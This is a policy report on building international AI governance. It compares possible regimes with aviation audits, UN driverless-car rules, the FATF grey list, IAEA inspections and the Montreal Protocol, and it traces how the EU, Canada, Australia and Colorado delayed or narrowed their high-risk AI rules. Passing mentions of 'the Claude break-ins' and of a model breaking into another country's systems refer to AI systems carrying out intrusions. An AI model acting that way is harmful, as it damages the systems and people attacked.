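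In *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report on the summit, 谭 (2026) paraphrases Guterres as saying that no single model exists for dealing with AI risks. Guterres did not ask for identical laws, but hoped that countries could work together through comparable evaluations and common terms, and that each would become better able to test whether a system is safe in local conditions. The summit was much smaller than the Geneva meeting, with more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes and civil society.

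The summit's Call to Action mostly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

A year is a tight deadline, since even the climate convention, which left most details for later, took about 15 months to negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline. The second UN Dialogue, in May 2027, falls about halfway to the deadline and would be a good time to check whether anyone has started drafting.

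### China's proposals and its talks with the United States

In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. A Chinese action plan from the same week treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance and supports the standards work of ISO, the IEC and the ITU. It also favours managing AI by category and sharing information about safety threats. Much of this is compatible with a risk-based baseline, but the plan consists of aims that a government could endorse in full without changing a law. Other governments may also hesitate to join an organization based in one of the two leading AI powers.

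China has meanwhile been talking to the United States directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

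President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, after which the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. The White House refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government refers to AI. The two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not commit to a common rule.

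The US and China planned their next exchange for November. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had been launched. It is unclear whether he meant that officials had met again.

The incident channel could still be useful, though it wouldn't help a job applicant in a third country. If a model developed in one country broke into systems in the other, a quick explanation might stop officials from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which is also one of the first tasks on Costa Rica's list.

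### How civil aviation checks governments

Cervera Navas, the EU official who compared AI with aviation in Geneva, said that the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, runs the system behind that claim:

1. ICAO's council adopts standards and attaches them as annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation.
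2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. Under Article 38, a government that does something different must notify ICAO.
3. ICAO's auditors check the government's laws, staff and inspections. They don't certify airlines or aircraft.
4. The government has to fix what the auditors find. If its oversight is seriously inadequate, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern".

ICAO's *Safety audit results* explains that the agency makes its findings available to all member states so that they can take any action they think necessary. ICAO can't ground a plane, but a member state can refuse to let an airline land. The EU, for example, publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace, often because their home countries supervise them badly. The risk of a ban gives governments a strong reason to cooperate with the auditors.

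The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They calculate a score from the answers:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) scores each country's safety oversight by the share of applicable audit questions it satisfies. The world average was 68.7% at the end of 2024, up from 62.5% ten years earlier, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members since 1999. Afghanistan had received only an audit of its documents, so ICAO has not checked it in the same way as the United States, even though the same rules may apply to both.

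Progress isn't steady either. Between 2014 and 2024, governments' scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. The right to notify differences is also limited in practice, since only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for finding and reporting them.

Flying has become much safer during the life of the programme, although ICAO also credits better technology and other measures. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* records 85 accidents, four of them fatal, on 38 million commercial flights in 2025. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single crash killed 260 people. One year's deaths could easily mislead regulators about whether a safeguard works, and the same would be true of rare AI disasters.

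### Driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are the first AI use with detailed global safety rules. The UN's vehicle forum adopted these rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes, because its members belong to two different agreements. The two resulting sets of rules have nearly the same requirements but very different legal effects.

More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and unanimously approved the rules as a UN regulation, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. These countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone sells it. For driverless systems, it works roughly like this:

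1. The manufacturer describes the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself, such as the types of road, weather and speed.
2. It prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions.
3. An approval authority examines the argument, audits the manufacturer's safety management and can demand more tests.
4. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the checks.
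5. The manufacturer monitors its vehicles on the road and reports safety problems. If vehicles don't match what the authority approved, the manufacturer must correct them or risk losing the approval.

The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't include mutual recognition. Its members consider the rules in their own legal systems and can decide not to adopt them. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Sidley said the United States would almost certainly not write the text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be more specific than the UN text.

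The United States and China together had about 8,000 privately operated robotaxis at the end of 2025. The regulation will be a binding international minimum for one dangerous use of AI, but it will apply mostly outside these two countries, which have the large fleets. A Chinese or American company will still need approval to sell driverless cars in a country that applies the regulation, so the rules can cover its exports.

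The regulation is not in force yet. UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the working group behind it told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, under which a new regulation takes effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). No compliance figures exist yet.

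The text contains few numbers. For instance, it requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Two authorities could therefore judge the same safety case differently, and a manufacturer might apply to the more lenient one. Officials have been writing guidance on how to interpret the text, which should reduce such differences.

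Even so, the rules took roughly ten years to write, and some definitions are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records a May 2026 proposal to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question until July.

A safety case could work for the hiring tool too. The company in A would state which jobs, languages and kinds of applicant the tool is for, and use test results to argue that it ranks those applicants fairly. An authority in C could then challenge a specific claim if the tests covered only English CVs.

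### Money laundering and the grey list

Money laundering is hard to detect, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has built a system of checks on it without a treaty. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989. Its standard consists of 40 recommendations, including that banks be required to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them.

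Officials from other countries review each government in turn. They grade its laws against the recommendations and, separately, judge whether the system works in practice, for example whether prosecutors win cases and courts confiscate criminals' money. A government with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree with it on a plan with deadlines. FATF tells other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on a separate "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea.

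Private companies do much of the enforcement, because banks become more cautious about customers in listed countries. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022 and came off in February 2024 after reforming its system.

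The sharp rise in compliance that Trager and colleagues cite is in laws and institutions. FATF's own reviewers have found that many countries with adequate laws still don't enforce them well. Listing also hurts a small economy more than a large one, since banks can stop dealing with a small economy at little cost. An AI list would have the same problem if Guatemala were easier to list than the United States.

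### The comparison with the nuclear agency

Balakrishnan's other model, the IAEA, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what it has, and inspectors visit its sites, measure the material and compare the results with the records. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The council imposed sanctions later that year.

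Nuclear inspections depend on the material being scarce and countable. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh uranium. They can't track AI models this way, because a model has no weight to measure and can be copied without removing the original. The advanced chips used to train frontier models are easier to count, so inspectors could check large data centres, but those checks could miss systems such as hiring tools that don't need a large data centre.

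Enforcement would be even harder to copy. The United States and China can both veto action by the Security Council, and they are home to most of the leading AI developers. The nuclear treaty also exempts the five states that tested weapons before 1967 from the full inspections other members must accept. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for countries that already have frontier models would leave out the developers it most needed to cover.

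### What carries over to AI

The three working systems suit some AI uses better than others:

| | Aviation | Driverless vehicles | Money laundering | Frontier models | Hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice failures? | Crashes, yes | Crashes, yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| How many producers or operators? | A few makers of large jets, many airlines | Dozens of companies | Thousands of banks | Few at the frontier | Potentially thousands |
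| What can a rule-breaker lose? | Access to foreign airports | Sales in strict countries | Easy access to foreign banks | Customers, and perhaps chips | Customers in strict countries |

As in aviation, only a few companies produce frontier models, so a small group of inspectors could know all the important ones. But a model's failure is easier to miss than a plane crash, as the Claude break-ins showed. To learn from accidents as aviation does, developers would therefore need to keep logs and search them.

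Checking hiring tools looks more like checking for money laundering, because the harm is hidden and thousands of organisations are involved. FATF's reviewers deal with this by examining whether the authorities look for crime and act on what they find. A reviewer of AI rules could likewise judge a regulator by how many hiring tools it tested last year, instead of how many complaints it received, and New York City's agency would have done badly on that measure.

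The shared interest in access is the hardest thing to reproduce. An airline that can't land abroad loses its international business, and a bank needs other banks to send money overseas. But a company with a big home market may not care much about selling its hiring tool in C, and anyone can download an open-weight model without asking for access. Countries could increase the penalty by acting together. If a dozen governments barred public bodies and private employers from using a tool that hadn't had the required tests, the company in A would lose 12 markets instead of one by skipping them.

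### Who would do the checking

If aviation is a guide, poorer countries would find it easier to pass an AI law than to enforce it. In western and central Africa, governments scored an average of 83% for their basic aviation legislation in 2024 but only 36% for resolving safety problems, according to ICAO. In Europe and the North Atlantic, the figures were 85% and 70%. Worldwide, 45% of states don't ensure that their aviation and accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because the industry pays better. AI companies pay much better than most ministries, so AI regulators should expect the same difficulty.

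According to 谭, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Bridgetown summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Countries could share this work, as small states can in aviation by delegating inspections to regional organisations, such as the one run by the East African Community, though each government remains responsible for the result. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes a voluntary programme that assesses how capable these organisations are, so that governments know which tasks they can safely delegate. A regional AI centre could test a hiring tool once in Spanish or Swahili for several countries, using the shared computing power that the Bridgetown participants proposed.

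The International Network of AI Safety Institutes could supply some of the methods. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and China and India were not founding members. The institutes have jointly tested models in several languages. However, most can't compel a company to hand over a model, and they focus more on advanced AI than on ordinary hiring software. They could train a regional centre's testers and check their results, but national regulators would have to keep the power to ban a tool.

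An international body that checked governments would not need to be very large. ICAO had just over 110 auditors on its roster in 2026, and it borrows many of its auditors from member states for short periods. But there are limits to what such a small programme can do. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and related activities, while governments postponed another seven. It identified 2,862 problems and closed 985, though some of those it closed may have dated from earlier years.

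Supporters of a baseline could try the method on hiring tools before asking every country to accept it. Suppose 12 countries agreed to the minimum and reviewed four of them each year. Reviewers from other members would read the law, ask to see the regulator's inspection records, and follow one applicant's complaint to its outcome. They would then pick ten tools that local employers use and run the same CVs through each. A country that failed would have a year to fix the problem before the others published the result and stopped accepting its certificates. Each country would be reviewed every three years, which is frequent enough to notice when a regulator has stopped inspecting but probably too slow to keep up with changes in the tools. The regulators would therefore also need to exchange incident reports between reviews.

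## Do rules for high-risk uses get extended or cut back?

Reviewing countries every three years is useful only if their rules are still in place. The two-phase proposal depends on countries putting high-risk duties into effect, learning from them, and then writing lighter duties for moderate-risk uses such as a shop's refund chatbot. Since the start of 2025, though, the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, Colorado has replaced its AI law with a narrower one, and Canada and Australia have dropped plans for similar rules. Lawmakers have also added rules in that time, mostly through separate measures against particular harms.

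### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Companies needed technical standards by those dates to turn the Act's general requirements into methods they could follow.

According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. National governments were also slow to set up the authorities and outside inspection bodies that the Act relies on. The provider of the hiring tool would have had to show that its data was "sufficiently representative" without an official method for doing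 so.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, which FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes, the high-risk duties would start once standards and other support were available, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls a "fixed timeline", and made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan around them, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards bodies finish early.

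Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
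| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will also exempt more products from the duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system already on the market on 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it later. If providers launched ten new hiring tools a month, the extra 16 months would exempt another 160. Many would soon lose the exemption because providers update AI software often, but a provider might put off a useful improvement to keep the exemption.

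### What else the EU changed

According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, lawmakers added the two bans after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The bans cover systems designed to produce the forbidden material. They also cover other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The bans took effect within about a year of the scandal, while the duties the EU agreed in 2024 for AI used in hiring had not yet started.

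Other changes narrowed the Act. Most of its high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which the EU will regulate through its machinery law instead. But lawmakers rejected one cut the Commission had requested, according to the law firm Cooley. That cut would have ended registration for systems whose providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption, making misclassified systems harder to find.

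*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, says it is misleading to describe the Act simply as delayed, because the list of banned practices grew from eight to ten. But one duty already in force was weakened, so the guide isn't quite right that nothing in force was rolled back. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

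The European Union justifies the delay in the amending regulation by saying that missing standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the changes don't lower the level of protection. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks welcomed the extra time. The Greens and the Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, while several centrist and right-wing groups thought the simplification didn't go far enough. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict and that the delay only postpones the problem.

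### Canada, Australia and Colorado

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The bill ended when the government suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, while a parliamentary committee was still reviewing it clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* says that many people had already objected to the lack of prior consultation with industry or civil society. In June 2026 the government published a national AI strategy, and Miller Thomson reports that comprehensive AI legislation is "for now, not contemplated". The government has instead introduced a privacy bill, C-36, that would regulate automated decisions, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*.

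Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including requirements for testing, transparency and accountability. The guardrails never became law, and on 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead, as Reuters reported in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, call this a "major reversal". Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes it as a pause that gave business what it wanted.

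In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators couldn't agree on amendments and postponed it to June (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). xAI then challenged the law in court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

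Observers disagree about whether Colorado retreated from AI regulation. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says it did not, while EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the new law repeals significant parts of the old one. The details support both descriptions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the legislature removed the duties to manage risks and assess a system's impact. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) adds that the legislature dropped the general duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

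Under the new law, the candidate ranked 240th would still learn that software had influenced her rejection, and she would get an explanation within 30 days. She could correct false data and ask for a human review, though the employer only has to provide one where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, must have the authority to change the decision and can't simply defer to the software. These requirements are more specific than most human oversight rules. Colorado kept most of the help for people after a bad decision but gave up much of the prevention, because companies no longer have to look for bias before they use the tool.

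### Laws that took effect or grew

South Korea's and Vietnam's AI laws took effect on schedule in early 2026, but neither has much of an enforcement record yet. South Korea's government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, and Vietnam gave systems already in operation 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law. They are narrower in that they cover only tools that make a significant decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The hiring tool would fall outside California's rules if a recruiter understood its ranking, reviewed it properly and could overrule it. Colorado's law would still cover the tool if the ranking affected the outcome.

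Colorado also passed a law on conversational AI services in 2026. This is closer to extending rules below the high-risk tier, because the law covers chatbots that make no decisions about jobs or loans. But the legislature wrote a new law for a specific product rather than applying a lighter version of its high-risk rules to chatbots.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during negotiations. These duties began on time in August 2025, even though the Commission hadn't requested any formal standards for them. Companies could instead follow a code of practice, which gives them less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. Although far fewer companies train such models than make high-risk products, the example shows that a regulator can start a duty with a temporary method and improve it later.

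### Adding uses to the EU's list

The Commission's power to add comparable uses to the high-risk list comes from Article 7 of the AI Act. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Commission adopts a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and sends it to Parliament and the Council.
2. Either institution can block the act within three months, which either can extend to six.
3. If neither objects, the use joins the list.

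The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. Its power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

Article 7 doesn't cover moderate-risk uses such as the refund chatbot. Even if the chatbot qualified, its provider would face the full high-risk duties, so the EU would need a new law to create lighter duties.

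Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the high-risk list and the banned practices. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to widen the eight areas or add new ones. Under the original dates, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the rules for listed uses before the first report. It will now have eight months, and the duties for AI in regulated products will start on the day the report is due. The postponement has therefore weakened the review meant to guide any extension of the rules.

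### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began narrowly and expanded. It first covered eight chemicals: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Governments originally planned to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs and added more chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. In 1992 they added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and damage the ozone layer much less. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. The treaty now covers nearly 100 chemicals, and every UN member has joined.

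The HCFCs were roughly the treaty's moderate-risk tier, and negotiators could include them because they had a common unit for harm. Each chemical has an ozone depletion potential, which compares the damage from one tonne of it with the damage from one tonne of CFC-11. A country's consumption is then:

consumption = production + imports − exports, with each amount multiplied by its ozone depletion potential

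The common refrigerant HCFC-22 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 55. Governments could disagree about how fast to cut it without arguing about how much it damaged the ozone layer compared with a CFC.

The treaty's procedures helped too. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Governments can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and poorer members got extra time and a fund to help them switch. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the substitutes.

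An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rules, panels and fund. For example, members might tighten the pass mark for hiring tools by a two-thirds vote but require ratification to extend the rules to refund chatbots. The common unit would be harder to copy because nobody has a conversion rate between a biased ranking and a wrong answer about refunds. AI companies also have less to gain from the rules than CFC makers, which could sell new refrigerants to replace the banned ones. For a chatbot supplier, testing is mostly an added expense.

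### Why governments pulled back

In all four cases of retreat, the government acted before any company had to comply with the high-risk duties, so none had tested whether the duties worked. These cases are therefore evidence about how hard it is to start such rules, but offer little evidence about whether governments would extend rules that were already working.

Missing standards explain much of the EU's delay, and the Commission's attempt to tie the start date to them suggests the concern was genuine. But they don't explain why Canada and Australia gave up on their proposals, or why Colorado removed duties instead of postponing them. Delay can also suit the people writing the standards, if they work for companies that would have to comply. This is a reason to make the process more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards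 for AI* (2026) asked the Commission on 27 November to do so.

Industry pressure is easiest to see in Colorado, where companies campaigned against the 2024 law and xAI sued. Companies have kept asking for concessions since, and in October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce requested at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The complaints about the original law may still have been justified. Polis himself had called it a "complex compliance regime", and the near-unanimous votes for the replacement suggest that few legislators still wanted to defend the original.

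Competition for investment may explain more of the pattern, because it could affect all four governments at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (Mach, 2026), a Canadian technology lawyer says a "middle power" would struggle to keep AI companies if it had the strictest law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports similar warnings that technology companies would avoid Colorado. Australia presented its plan partly as a way to attract data centres. The evidence that companies actually leave is weak. A common baseline would reduce the fear of losing companies among countries that joined, because none of them could attract a company by dropping the shared duties.

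Attention has also moved towards frontier models. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* notes that Australia's plan, which has no mandatory guardrails, gave a new AI Safety Institute the job of monitoring AI capabilities and risks. Illinois now requires annual independent audits under its AI safety law (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*), and the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models on schedule while postponing those for hiring tools. But this shift can be only part of the explanation, since Colorado and California are about to start rules on automated decisions, which suggests that some governments can work on both.

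### Which steps should come first

This record suggests starting with duties that don't need a technical standard. An employer can tell applicants about the ranking tool, explain a rejection and name someone who will hear a complaint before any standard is finished. Colorado also kept duties of this kind. Even the Chamber of Commerce suggested, as one fallback, that Colorado phase in the duties, starting with the most important ones, such as human review.

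Testing should come next, but countries should agree on a method before they set a start date. For hiring tools, they could publish a set of CVs in several languages, specify how to calculate the gap between men's and women's scores, and try the method on ten tools. The agreement should also define the lighter duties for moderate-risk uses from the start, even if those duties don't apply to any use yet. Governments could then extend the baseline by adding a use to a list.

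Neither fixed dates nor triggers have a good record by themselves. Colorado's start date moved from February 2026 to June and then to January 2027, and the EU changed its own date with less than a week to spare. A trigger that waits for standards could be worse, because the duties might never start if the standards never arrived. Countries could combine the two:

start date = six months after the test method is ready, or 1 January 2030, whichever comes first

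If the method wasn't ready by 2030, a simple fallback test in the agreement would apply. The provider might run 400 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex through its system and publish the results. Companies would then gain much less from a late standard. Governments could still agree to move the final date, but that would be harder under a treaty than it was in Brussels or Denver, because other countries would have to consent.

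An incident trigger is more useful for extending the rules later. The EU's new bans show that lawmakers can act quickly after a scandal, but a biased ranking tool rarely causes one. If governments had to assess a use and vote on it after confirmed incidents or once it had many users, they would also consider less visible harms. The agreement should schedule the first general review for three years after the duties start, so that a postponement doesn't leave reviewers with only a few months of evidence. It should also give tools already on the market a deadline of perhaps one year. Otherwise, the employer in C could keep using an untested version indefinitely.
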